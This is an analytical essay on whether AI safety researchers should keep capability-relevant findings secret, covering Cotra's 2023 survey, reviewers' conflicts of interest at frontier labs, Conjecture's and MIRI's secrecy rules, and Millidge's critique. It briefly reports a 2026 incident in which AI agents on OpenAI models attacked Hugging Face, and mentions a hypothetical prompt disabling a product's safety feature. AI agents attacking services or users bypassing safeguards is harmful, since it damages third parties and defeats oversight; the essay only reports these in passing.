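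In 2018 Soares defended keeping results within one institute. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported a network of people from many organisations who would promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities and would share their findings freely with one another. He now expected that interpretability, if it succeeded, would produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and that researchers would then have to stop sharing their work openly. He did not think the field had reached that point, and he considered openly published capabilities research a more urgent problem.

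He left the choice to the researchers, writing that the tradeoff was "not my tradeoff to make". His proposal had no admission procedure, no judge and no penalty for breaking the promise. Commenters suggested some of the missing parts, including confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels and a forum off the public internet. One hoped somebody would make it their job to build and test these things, but there is no record that anyone did.

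The most detailed objection was that the effect of secrecy depends on how interpretability advances. If it advances through one large insight, a closed group might find that insight without much loss, but if it advances as software does, through thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add features, secrecy would greatly hinder progress. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let every developer look inside a model. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest progress will come from people who expect capable systems to be aligned automatically.

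In a comment under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, a researcher who supports closed research advised people to keep their work within a "local cluster". When a reader asked how that would work beyond a single organisation and whether anyone had tried it, he replied that he mostly meant a single research group and had nothing better to offer independent researchers or small organisations. He wondered about a version of LessWrong on which authors choose who can read each post.

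### Cotra's survey

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that people who could each act alone should consider holding a vote. The closest thing to such a vote on record in AI safety is a 2023 survey by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

Cotra wanted to invite researchers to apply for grants to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the results to hasten superhuman AI by attracting investment or helping engineers improve their models. She thought the benefits outweighed this, since better measurements could persuade people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and could support precautions that tighten as capabilities grow. Before going ahead, she asked whether most informed people would want her to stop.

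She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on reducing extreme risks from AI for several years. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the grants she might make. She tried to include the main schools of thought, such as academics, frontier lab employees, policy specialists and people from MIRI. She also asked whom else to include, but received no suggestions. Thirty people (64%) replied, and 17 of them let her name them, including Bostrom, Soares, Christiano and Hubinger.

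The main question asked whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else she could do with her time. The five answers differed in confidence as well as direction:

| Answer | What it meant | People |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | As confident as the person ever gets on debated questions of AI strategy | 11 |
| Lean positive | Less confident than on other such questions | 14 |
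| No idea | About 50%, or swinging widely around it | 4 |
| Lean negative | Less confident than on some other such questions | 1 |
| Negative | As confident as the person ever gets on such questions | 0 |

Cotra concluded that 29 of the 30 people who replied would not vote to stop her, counting the four who were undecided as willing to let her proceed. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the plan, opponents would have been a minority, 18 of 47. If everyone had been given a veto, the one person who leaned against the plan could have stopped it.

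First reactions were less favourable than considered answers. When she asked for people's instinct, 16 chose "Yay, I like it!", 11 said they were torn, and the other three either disliked the idea or had no strong instinct. She also asked people to rate how independent their views were, from 1 (almost complete deference to others) to 5 (a well-developed independent view), and 25 chose 4 or 5.

Eight people let Cotra publish their ratings, and four of them shared comments. Soares, who answered "No idea", feared that tests would miss the real problems and give false reassurance, and he saw no workable plan for responding if they did reveal danger. He would have preferred work on hard limits to capabilities. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what she funded. He thought a $5 million training run on game environments would be bad, and that fine-tuning runs costing under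 $1 million were probably good. He rated his independence 5, but wrote that he had learned much of his thinking from Yudkowsky and people with similar views, and that this probably still affected him somewhat. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "Positive", but thought it about as likely as not that Cotra had something better to do.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had picked the 47 people herself, and her request opened with "I want to launch". She could also see who gave each answer. Respondents who hoped for grants had a reason to give the answers she wanted, although the results don't show whether any of them did so for that reason. One respondent, Christiano, was her husband, and her email had cited work by a group under his organisation as an example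 of what she wanted. She disclosed the marriage and barred the group from applying.

Cotra acknowledged in her email that the result would depend on whom she asked, and hoped that a clear majority would hold with other reasonable panels. Given the margin, it probably would have. But her question was easier to put to a panel than a hazardous finding would be, because she meant to publish the request anyway and could send the full plan to 47 people. A researcher who believes her idea is dangerous can't do that without giving up most of the secrecy she is asking about. Cotra also didn't have to accept the verdict, so the survey doesn't show what would have happened if 16 people had told her to stop.

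### Do the judges agree?

People who nearly all agree about one funding plan may still disagree about a research finding. Hobbhahn and Chan asked five people whether researchers should publish interpretability work, and the answers would lead to very different policies. Three of the five, including Neel Nanda, signed with only their first names.

| Contributor | Preferred policy | Main reason or condition |
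|---|---|---|
| Richard | Publish almost everything | The field has much larger worries |
| Stephen Casper | Publish, above all methods that make models more readable but weaker | Often better not to start work that is too risky to publish |
| Neel Nanda | Publish, and make results easy to build on | Check whether a result helps capabilities researchers directly without adding understanding |
| Lucius | Prepare for secrecy now | Real understanding of models would probably bring massive capability gains |
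| Soares | Share freely within a large community closed to the rest of the world | Members promise not to use the results to advance capabilities |

Lucius and Nanda disagree mainly about what researchers should do now, not about what has happened so far. Both thought that interpretability had barely affected capabilities because it was still bad at explaining models, and Soares wrote in the same month that the field was probably not close to insights that would improve them much. All three expected this to change if the field succeeded. Lucius concluded that researchers should set up confidentiality agreements and vetting while there was time. Nanda concluded that they should continue their research, since the field would not be worth protecting if it remained this weak. A panel that included both might agree about nearly every paper today but disagree about the first important one.

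The record does contain two verdicts on one body of work, Anthropic's research on transformer circuits. In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the supporter of local clusters said this research should have stayed private. A reply, evidently Nanda's, called it great and said that the upside could be huge if it drew many researchers into interpretability. The first commenter agreed that the research was great but still expected its publication to have been "pretty harmful", because it also inspires people who want to improve models' designs, and he gave Hyena as an example. Both knew about the same papers and consequences but gave different weight to attracting people to the field, so more information about the finding would not have settled their disagreement.

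These exchanges are too few to show how often reviewers disagree. Hobbhahn and Chan chose people with different views and asked them about a whole field, while Cotra asked a broader group about one plan. The two results may therefore differ as much because of the questions as because of the people. Nobody has published a test in which several reviewers separately read the same drafts and give a verdict on each. Without one, nobody can estimate how much a reviewer's decision depends on the draft and how much on the reviewer.

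There is also no public tally of how many ideas MIRI or Conjecture considered for release, how many they approved, how long the decisions took or whether anyone later regretted a decision. Conjecture could probably compile part of it, since every secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it. But its policy is that people without a need to know should ideally not learn even how many secret projects exist.

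## Can someone who works at a frontier lab judge fairly?

The researcher with the 20% saving needs to ask someone who knows whether such savings hold up in large models. Most people with that knowledge work for companies that could profit from her idea. Their pay, shares and loyalties create conflicts of interest that could bias their judgment. The companies' commercial interest more often lies in keeping capability gains secret than in publishing them.

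Journalists, relying mostly on anonymous staff, have described how labs treat their own employees' papers. Nobody has published a comparable account of how lab employees judge outsiders' drafts, so arguments about whether they do it fairly rest largely on their incentives.

### Which way each conflict pushes

Suppose the reviewer works at a frontier lab, Lab A. If the change really cuts training costs by 20%, a lab that adopts it can do 25% more training for the same money (1/0.8 = 1.25). Whether publication would suit Lab A depends on which labs already use the change.

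| Who already uses the change | If the author publishes | If she withholds it | What suits Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lab A and all its rivals gain | Nobody gains, unless the reviewer takes the idea to work, and then only Lab A does | Secrecy if he uses the idea, otherwise (weakly) release |
| Only Lab A | Rivals catch up | Lab A keeps its lead | Secrecy |
| Only Lab A's rivals | Lab A catches up, and so do smaller companies | Lab A stays behind, unless the reviewer takes the idea to work | Release, or secrecy if he uses the idea |
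| Every frontier lab | Smaller companies catch up | Nothing changes | Secrecy (weakly) |

If a lab employee advises the author to keep quiet, she will probably take it as a sign of caution. It may be, but in most rows of the table that advice also suits his employer.

Shares give the reviewer a personal interest in the outcome. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that labs competing for researchers offer equity that can turn early employees into billionaires. Pay packages for the scarcest specialists reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. A single idea rarely changes a company's value much. If exclusive use of an idea would raise the lab's share value by 0.1%, a reviewer with $10 million in shares would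 gain $10,000 from keeping it unpublished, but he would gain $500,000 if the increase were 5%. He is therefore most tempted to block publication of the few findings where a good review matters most.

A financial stake in the industry can also bias a reviewer towards publication. People whose savings depend on AI companies have a reason to believe that faster progress is safe, and a reviewer who believes this will see little harm in publishing. This bias may grow if the most worried employees leave first. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, amid arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

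Employment contracts at technology companies usually forbid staff to reveal company secrets, which limits a lab reviewer's ability to share his most useful knowledge. If Lab A already uses the change, its reviewer knows that publication would teach it nothing, but he can't say so without revealing how Lab A trains its models. Conjecture's policy would treat that remark as a leak. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to 72news.ru, so a careful reviewer will say less than he knows. He can give a verdict without reasons, but then the author can't check it. Contracts also commonly give employers rights to inventions that staff make in their field. If reading the draft leads him to a better version of the idea, Lab A may own that version, and the author may never hear of it.

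A reviewer who trains models can't forget what he has read. Even if he never copies an idea he reviewed, he may abandon a dead end sooner or listen more favourably to a colleague's similar proposal, perhaps without noticing why. He may also change employers. According to figures from the data company Zeki, published by Nolan, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An idea could reach several labs this way while alignment researchers at universities still know nothing about it.

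Loyalty to a lab can lead someone to argue sincerely, on safety grounds, for what serves its commercial interest. He may have joined because he thinks the world is safer if a careful company leads. He may then conclude that a 20% saving would be dangerous in rivals' hands but useful in Lab A's, and advise the author to tell only his colleagues. He may be right about Lab A, but his counterparts at other labs can reason the same way about theirs.

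Not all lab employees are loyal in this sense. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Researchers have also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states, according to 72news.ru. Because they are hard to replace, they risk less than most people do by disagreeing with their employer.

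Findings that make the employer look bad create another conflict. Suppose the researcher also discovers that a simple prompt switches off a safety feature in Lab A's product. Lab A would probably prefer to keep this quiet, and a reviewer there could honestly call the finding dangerous, since people might use the prompt. But users and other researchers can't guard against a flaw they don't know about. Conjecture explicitly excluded risks to the company's reputation from its secrecy rules.

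### What lab employees know that others don't

The main argument for lab reviewers is their inside knowledge, and this advantage grows as labs publish less. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (January 2026) reports that companies now keep private some research they might once have shared. An academic who follows the published literature therefore sees a shrinking share of the field's research.

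Labs also employ many of the people qualified to judge. According to Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, reported by Nolan, the number of such staff is growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. A rule against lab reviewers would exclude more of the field's expertise every year.

The independent-error model used earlier to compare voting rules can show roughly how much bias a lab employee's knowledge can offset. In that model, each person's errors had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a lab employee's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, but his conflicts of interest shift all his estimates in one direction. Each reviewer in the table decides alone.

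| Reviewer | Harmful finding (value −1) gets out | Useful finding (value +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, unbiased | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Lab employee, unbiased | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Lab employee, biased by 0.5 towards secrecy | 0.001 | 0.84 |
| Lab employee, biased by 0.5 towards release | 0.16 | over 0.99 |
| Lab employee, biased by 1 towards secrecy | under 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Lab employee, biased by 1 towards release | 0.50 | over 0.99 |

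With a bias of 0.5 in either direction, the lab employee still does at least as well as the unbiased outsider on both kinds of finding. With a bias of 1, he either suppresses half the useful findings or releases half the harmful ones. Nobody knows how large these errors and biases really are. Assuming his error is half the outsider's is probably generous, because he knows more about whether an idea works than about how much it would help safety, and the verdict depends on both.

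### Where Conjecture's four candidates went

None of the four people Conjecture considered as outside judges in July 2022 worked at a frontier lab at the time. Yudkowsky and Hubinger were at MIRI, Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, and Wentworth worked independently. Christiano and Hubinger had both worked at OpenAI earlier in their careers. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI before he moved to Anthropic, according to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

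Two of the four have since acquired ties to frontier labs. Hubinger wrote on his forum profile in early 2026 that he was Anthropic's head of Alignment Stress-Testing and that his posts did not represent the company's positions. Christiano became an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and holds a significant stake in it. Axios reported that he would also join the company's board, but the foundation describes his role on that board as that of a non-voting observer.

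Neither move shows that either man's judgment got worse, but anyone still using Conjecture's list would have to check it again. If a project that began in 2022 came up for release in 2026, one of the four proposed judges would work for a competitor and another would sit on the board of a competitor's parent. Excluding both would leave Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Because Conjecture required a strong majority of its outside judges, losing two would give each remaining opinion more weight.

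Employers other than labs can also bias a judge. In 2022, two of the four candidates worked at MIRI, which kept its own research private by default, so a list without any lab employees could still have leaned towards secrecy.

### How labs review their own employees' papers

Labs decide which of their employees' papers may be published, and commercial reasons have influenced those decisions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report, adds that researchers now needed several approvals and that some strategically sensitive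 papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

A six-month delay gives Google a six-month head start on anything useful in a paper. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that the company had reason to want one, because its researchers had invented the transformer but it was late to profit from it. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers across industries would lose access to valuable work. She has an interest too, since startups like hers can build for free on what larger companies publish.

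Protecting trade secrets does not explain everything in the report. According to Sherwood News, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google had an obvious interest in withholding the work on its own models, but its interest in withholding the work on OpenAI's is less clear. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a rival.

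Google's earlier reviews caused similar complaints. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters investigation, described an extra check that the company added that year for research on sensitive topics. A draft paper on content recommendation systems warned of political polarisation, but the published version said the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in another paper after company reviewers asked for a change.

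The following February, Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about a paper he had co-written on extracting training data from large language models. He called the company lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". Google later promised to change its research oversight, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, and a research director told staff they had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

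Four people told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this contributed to the departure of at least two employees, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. Cunningham thought the team was caught between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope, according to Briefly's summary of the same article. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had urged the company to lead responsibly and take responsibility for outcomes. Both accounts could be true, because a larger team can publish more and still avoid unwelcome subjects. Nobody outside OpenAI has compared what its economists wanted to publish with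 what the company released.

These reports can't show how often labs suppress research, because unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters than people whose papers passed review easily. None of the reports describes a lab employee giving dishonest advice to an outsider. But the Google cases in particular suggest that an employer can weaken or delay a paper for reasons unrelated to its danger. A reviewer who has worked under such rules may come to treat commercial sensitivity as an ordinary part of deciding whether to publish.

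### Outsiders have interests too

Some outsiders depend on labs for access. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts and only redacted confidential information.

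Depending on a lab for access can influence an evaluator even when the lab makes no demands. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings. To their credit, they also acknowledged that some of their choices in drafting, editing and redacting reflected a fear of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after future incidents, The Indian Express reported.

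Asking only university researchers doesn't remove such ties either. OpenAI employs academic economists part-time on its research team while they keep their university posts. People also carry loyalties or grievances from earlier jobs. Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. If he reviewed a draft that discussed OpenAI's work, its author might wonder whether his time there had made him better informed, more hostile, or both.

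Outsiders can have less visible ties to labs through their funding. The OpenAI Foundation makes grants and holds a large stake in OpenAI, so a nonprofit that takes its money depends on an owner of a frontier lab. Funders without such a stake also have views about which research is worthwhile. Some of Cotra's respondents may have hoped for grants, and a reviewer in that position might hesitate to call a project dangerous if the funder favours it.

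Rivalry between research agendas tends to push judges towards withholding. Someone who thinks interpretability is a dead end will see little safety benefit in what the 20% researcher learned about her component, so almost any capability gain will seem to outweigh it. A competitor on the same problem may want to delay her paper until he has published his own, and even an honest one may overrate a finding's danger because he has spent years on the problem and thinks it matters enormously.

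Some reviewers have publicly committed to secrecy or openness and would be embarrassed to change their minds. This is less troubling than a financial stake, because an author can read what they have written and choose reviewers who disagree with each other. A public position can still make people distrust a reviewer. Christiano was appointed to the US government's AI safety institute in 2024, although staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had threatened to resign over the expected appointment, according to at least two anonymous sources cited by VentureBeat. The article's headline called him an "effective altruist", after a movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI.

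### Disclosure, recusal and other safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to disclose the conflict, but experiments suggest that this can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins they could see only from a distance. Advisers had a closer look, and some of them earned more if the estimates were higher. When these advisers disclosed their incentive, they exaggerated more than advisers who had the same incentive but did not disclose it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and made worse estimates. The researchers suggested that some advisers felt entitled to exaggerate after disclosing, and that others exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted.

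Those listeners at least knew that the advice would be too high. The researcher with the 20% idea can't tell which way to adjust for the bias of a reviewer who says he owns shares in Lab A, because that depends on who already uses the change and what the reviewer will do with the idea.

Disclosure may work better before the review starts. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. An author could therefore ask possible reviewers about their shares, employers, grants and current projects before sending anyone a draft. Someone who works on training costs might then decline to review it.

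Recusal, a reviewer's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest, works when the conflict concerns one company. Christiano has agreed to recuse himself in his government job from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The government therefore loses his advice on evaluations, which were a large part of his work there. Recusal would lose more expertise in reviews of capability findings. A cheaper way to train models affects every frontier lab, so a strict rule would force all their employees to withdraw from the cases where their knowledge is most useful. Ethics boards in other fields have legal recusal rules, but no such rules apply when a forum author asks a friend at a lab for advice.

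In the discussion of whether to publish interpretability work, Stephen Casper wrote that people who work on risky things should be "divested from potential windfalls". He meant the researchers, but the rule could also apply to their reviewers. Selling shares in Lab A would remove a reviewer's direct gain from its success, but would not affect his salary, hopes of promotion, loyalty to colleagues or duty of confidentiality. Few people would give up shares worth millions to review drafts, so a divestment rule would mostly select academics, nonprofit staff and people who left the labs before becoming rich. Former employees who have sold their shares may be the best compromise, though their inside knowledge goes out of date quickly.

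Confidentiality agreements deal with the risk that a reviewer passes on the idea or uses it. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign agreements that repeated its policy, and expected the threat of a ruined reputation to restrain its partners. It also calculated that if 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 21% chance that all of them keep it. For five reviewers, the same calculation gives 77%. Authors can more easily enforce a promise not to share an idea than a promise not to use it, because nobody can see why a lab chose one experiment over another.

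A reviewer who works at Lab A isn't neutral even if he keeps to a confidentiality agreement. If nobody uses the idea yet, a reviewer who could take it to work would benefit from secrecy, because Lab A would have an exclusive advantage. If he can't take it to work, Lab A gains only if the author publishes, so he has a weak interest in release. The agreement therefore protects the author's idea better than it protects her from biased advice.

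An author can also show the reviewer a redacted summary. She might write that she changed one component of a small model and reduced its training cost by 20%, without naming the component. The reviewer could tell her how often savings of that size carry over to larger models, but not whether this one will or whether anyone already uses the change. She would lose much of the advantage of asking a lab employee, but naming the component would tell an expert where to look for the saving.

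Whoever summarizes the work also decides what the reviewer can notice. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The Indian Express reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. With only the first set, they would have been less likely to find what was missing. An author who wants credit for her idea might similarly leave out the detail that makes it dangerous, without meaning to mislead anyone.

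The researcher could instead divide the judgment among several people. A lab employee could answer a narrow question, such as whether savings found in small models usually survive in large ones, and people without lab ties could decide whether to publish. The employee's conflicts of interest could still bias his answer, but he would no longer be weighing the world's interests against his employer's. An employee of a competing lab could check the answer, since the two companies' interests differ when only one of them already uses the idea. This would expose the idea to two labs instead of one, so the researcher should first decide how much of it the question needs to reveal.

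## What happens when a few senior people decide?

Authors tend to overrate their own work, and lab employees have their employers' interests to consider. An author in doubt may therefore prefer to ask a few experienced people who know the field and trust one another. Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to consult a senior colleague relies on such people, and Conjecture gave such people formal powers. Most of what outsiders know about such groups comes from people who worked in or near one, and those with complaints have more reason to write.

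### Experience, consistency and fewer leaks

Senior researchers have watched more ideas fail, so one of them may recognise a newcomer's discovery as a method that several groups tried and dropped. A small group that hears many cases can also apply one standard to all of them, while authors who each ask a friend may get opposite advice about the same finding. The group may also notice that two findings, each harmless alone, are dangerous together. Conjecture wanted its coordinator to have this kind of overview, including a map of what the company was deliberately not working on.

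Choosing people you already know also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for his new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had to vet strangers and that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours one central organisation whose researchers share everything with one another and nothing with outsiders, but criticises MIRI for falling short of this.

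Conjecture's calculation about keeping secrets is also a reason to tell few people. If each of n people keeps every secret with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that they all do is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the other columns use the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 5 people do | All 10 do | All 30 do |
|---|---|---|---|
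| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture chose these probabilities as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, a leak becomes more likely than not once 14 people know, but at 99% it takes 69 people.

An estimate from real conspiracies is far more optimistic. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* reports that the physicist David Robert Grimes put the chance of a leak at 1 in 250,000 per person per unit of time. If the unit is a year, 30 people would have a better than 99.8% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Grimes meant this as a best case, in which everyone tries to keep the secret and no outsider investigates. Alphr's *If your conspiracy theory were real* adds that a critic found his statistical assumptions far from sound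 but accepted that secrets are harder to keep as more people learn them. Conspirators usually have a selfish reason to keep quiet, which a researcher with a dangerous result lacks. Nobody has estimated a leak rate for research groups.

Dividing secrets among groups limits how much one person can leak. Suppose the 30 people form six groups of five, and each group holds one secret. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the probability that somebody talks is 0.79, but that person can reveal only one secret, and any particular secret stays safe with probability 0.77. This is why Conjecture shares secrets only with people who need them. The drawback is that only the coordinator can compare the groups' work, so nobody else can tell whether the coordinator treats them consistently.

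*My Mental Model of Infohazards* starts from the same worry about leaks and rejects keeping secrets within small circles altogether. It argues that if every shared secret gets out eventually, then a secret known to several people but not to everyone is "basically just a power play" for a head start. In its view, anyone who learns such a secret should publish it after some responsible disclosure to the government. The argument also assumes that nothing can be extremely dangerous once everyone knows how it works, and the post says most alignment researchers probably disagree with it on this point. But even a temporary secret can be valuable, and the secret of the hydrogen bomb lasted more than two decades. A reply under the post doubted that one person can tell which hazards society could cope with. It favoured responsible disclosure, even though the authorities may not share the discoverer's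 values.

### Millidge's argument against secrecy

Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher who had worked at Conjecture, supported secrecy when he entered the field. By August 2023 he had largely changed his mind. He still thought someone who discovers how to train models 100 times faster should generally not share the method. But he believed people were calling far too many ideas infohazards, and that nothing in the system would correct them.

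He first argues that if an author hides an idea, nobody can tell her that others have tried it or that it contains an obvious mistake. Even an expert often can't judge an idea without an experiment, because many clever ideas in machine learning have failed in practice and many silly-sounding ones have worked. Alignment researchers often don't run the experiment, because it takes a lot of work and colleagues may disapprove of it as capabilities research. Many don't search the literature either, since a long search seems wasted on an idea they have already decided not to pursue.

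As a result, dangerous ideas seem easy to find. Millidge had often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous, but when they told him what it was, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. He warned that an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried without success, because researchers can rarely publish failures.

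Claiming that one's idea is dangerous also brings status, because it implies that the researcher has a powerful idea and is responsible enough to keep it secret. Nobody can show that the idea is worthless while it stays hidden, so she risks nothing by exaggerating. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against a share, so its price stays too high.

When a few senior people decide, the authority to judge an idea depends on rank. An employee with a possibly dangerous idea takes it to her manager, who assesses the danger. Senior people also see more of the organisation's secrets, and an invitation to join a secret project marks a junior employee as trusted. Millidge has no objection if seniority reflects skill at assessing danger, but he thinks status usually matters more than skill.

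Finally, secrecy can give leaders power. They can defend any decision by claiming to have reasons too dangerous to share, which makes them impossible to question even when they are sincere. Cynical leaders can use the same claim to demand obedience, to keep employees from discussing misconduct with each other, or to threaten a whistleblower with dismissal.

Millidge describes what he saw but names no people, organisations or ideas, so readers can't check his cases. When his essay was discussed on LessWrong, one reader asked for examples that had since become harmless. A commenter, who stressed that he had no inside knowledge, had heard that people at Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting and judged it hazardous shortly before other researchers described it publicly. The technique asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. If the rumour is true, secrecy gained little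 time, which fits Millidge's view. But the technique worked very well, so it wasn't one of the overrated ideas he complains about.

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, also reports that as MIRI became more secretive, researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. (CFAR is a related organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.) They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Others discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion would bring it sooner. Someone in the wider community told her that if she expected it to take longer, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. She notes that Yudkowsky would reject this kind of argument.

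A former colleague disputed another part of her account and recalled that the two of them regularly miscommunicated. Soares reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they knew their discussions would stay private. Both experiences are plausible at one institute, because secrecy lets members of a project talk safely with each other but shuts everyone else out of those conversations.

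A reviewer can solve part of the problem Millidge describes. Someone who knows the literature can tell the researcher with the 20% saving that her idea is old. But then nobody checks the reviewer. Ideas the reviewer approves are eventually tested in the world, although their effects may be hard to trace, but the reviewer usually learns nothing more about the ideas they block. Another commenter on the essay, who thought infohazards were real, warned that a person can be bad at recognising them for a very long time without noticing. Experience in judging danger may therefore produce more confidence than skill, which weakens the main argument for leaving the decision to senior people.

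### Four conditions for calling an idea infohazardous

Millidge thinks people should call an idea infohazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
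4. It is purely a capabilities idea and has no implications for safety.

The researcher with the 20% saving can't show all this from her small runs, so under Millidge's rule she can publish, because anyone who wants secrecy has to justify it. From 2018, MIRI's default was to keep research private unless someone justified publishing it.

The conditions are better than a vague feeling that an idea is dangerous, but they have problems when used as a general rule. The second calls for an experiment that would make the idea more hazardous. Read literally, the fourth would let an author publish a method for training models 100 times faster if it also had some use in safety research.

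The commenter who warned about poor feedback also objected to requiring proof at scale. Future AI might be as different from today's models as a rocket is from an aeroplane, and early rockets would perform worse than aeroplanes for a long time. He considered theoretical neuroscience the most hazardous AI research, although its models did nothing very impressive. He suggested asking instead whether capabilities researchers would publish the idea anyway before powerful AI arrives. If so, an author can often wait and work on something else, and she loses little if the idea turns out to be wrong.

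He also thought the danger depends on who is speaking. An unknown person who correctly guesses the next breakthrough will probably attract no attention, but a prominent researcher who says the same thing in a conference keynote might. Members of a senior group therefore have to be more careful than the authors they advise. If outsiders learn that well-known researchers have blocked a particular idea, they may take that as evidence that the idea works.

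### Does progress depend on a few people?

Some researchers propose solving the feedback problem by sharing ideas within a group of trusted insiders. Millidge expects requests for review to overload such a group, but his larger objection is that its members are unlikely to come up with most of the insights alignment needs. Einstein made his early discoveries as a patent clerk, and could not have made them if physicists had shared their theories only among a few elite professors. If researchers had shared later advances in machine learning only with the experts of 2012, they would have shut out almost everyone who has contributed since.

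*The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, argued that talk of infohazards encourages the "great man" theory of science, in which lone geniuses solve whole problems. One commenter replied that a few people can find a central idea, but working out its consequences takes many. Another thought Claude Shannon had developed the central results of information theory without anyone else coming close. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor worried that a rival laboratory would beat them to it.

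Sceptics pointed out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, and that engineers with the first digital computers would soon have needed error-correcting codes even without Shannon's theory. Shannon's defenders replied that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient code, shared an office with Shannon, and that nobody had come up with anything comparable before. Even with seventy years of hindsight, the two sides could not agree on how long the same advance would have taken without Shannon. A reviewer has to make the same kind of estimate about a finding.

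Even if a few insights matter most, Shannon's case is a poor argument for relying on senior reviewers, because the people who produce those insights may not be the people who review them. According to his defenders, his theory surprised nearly everyone. If the established experts of the time had reviewed it, they might have missed its importance because they did not know there was a problem to solve.

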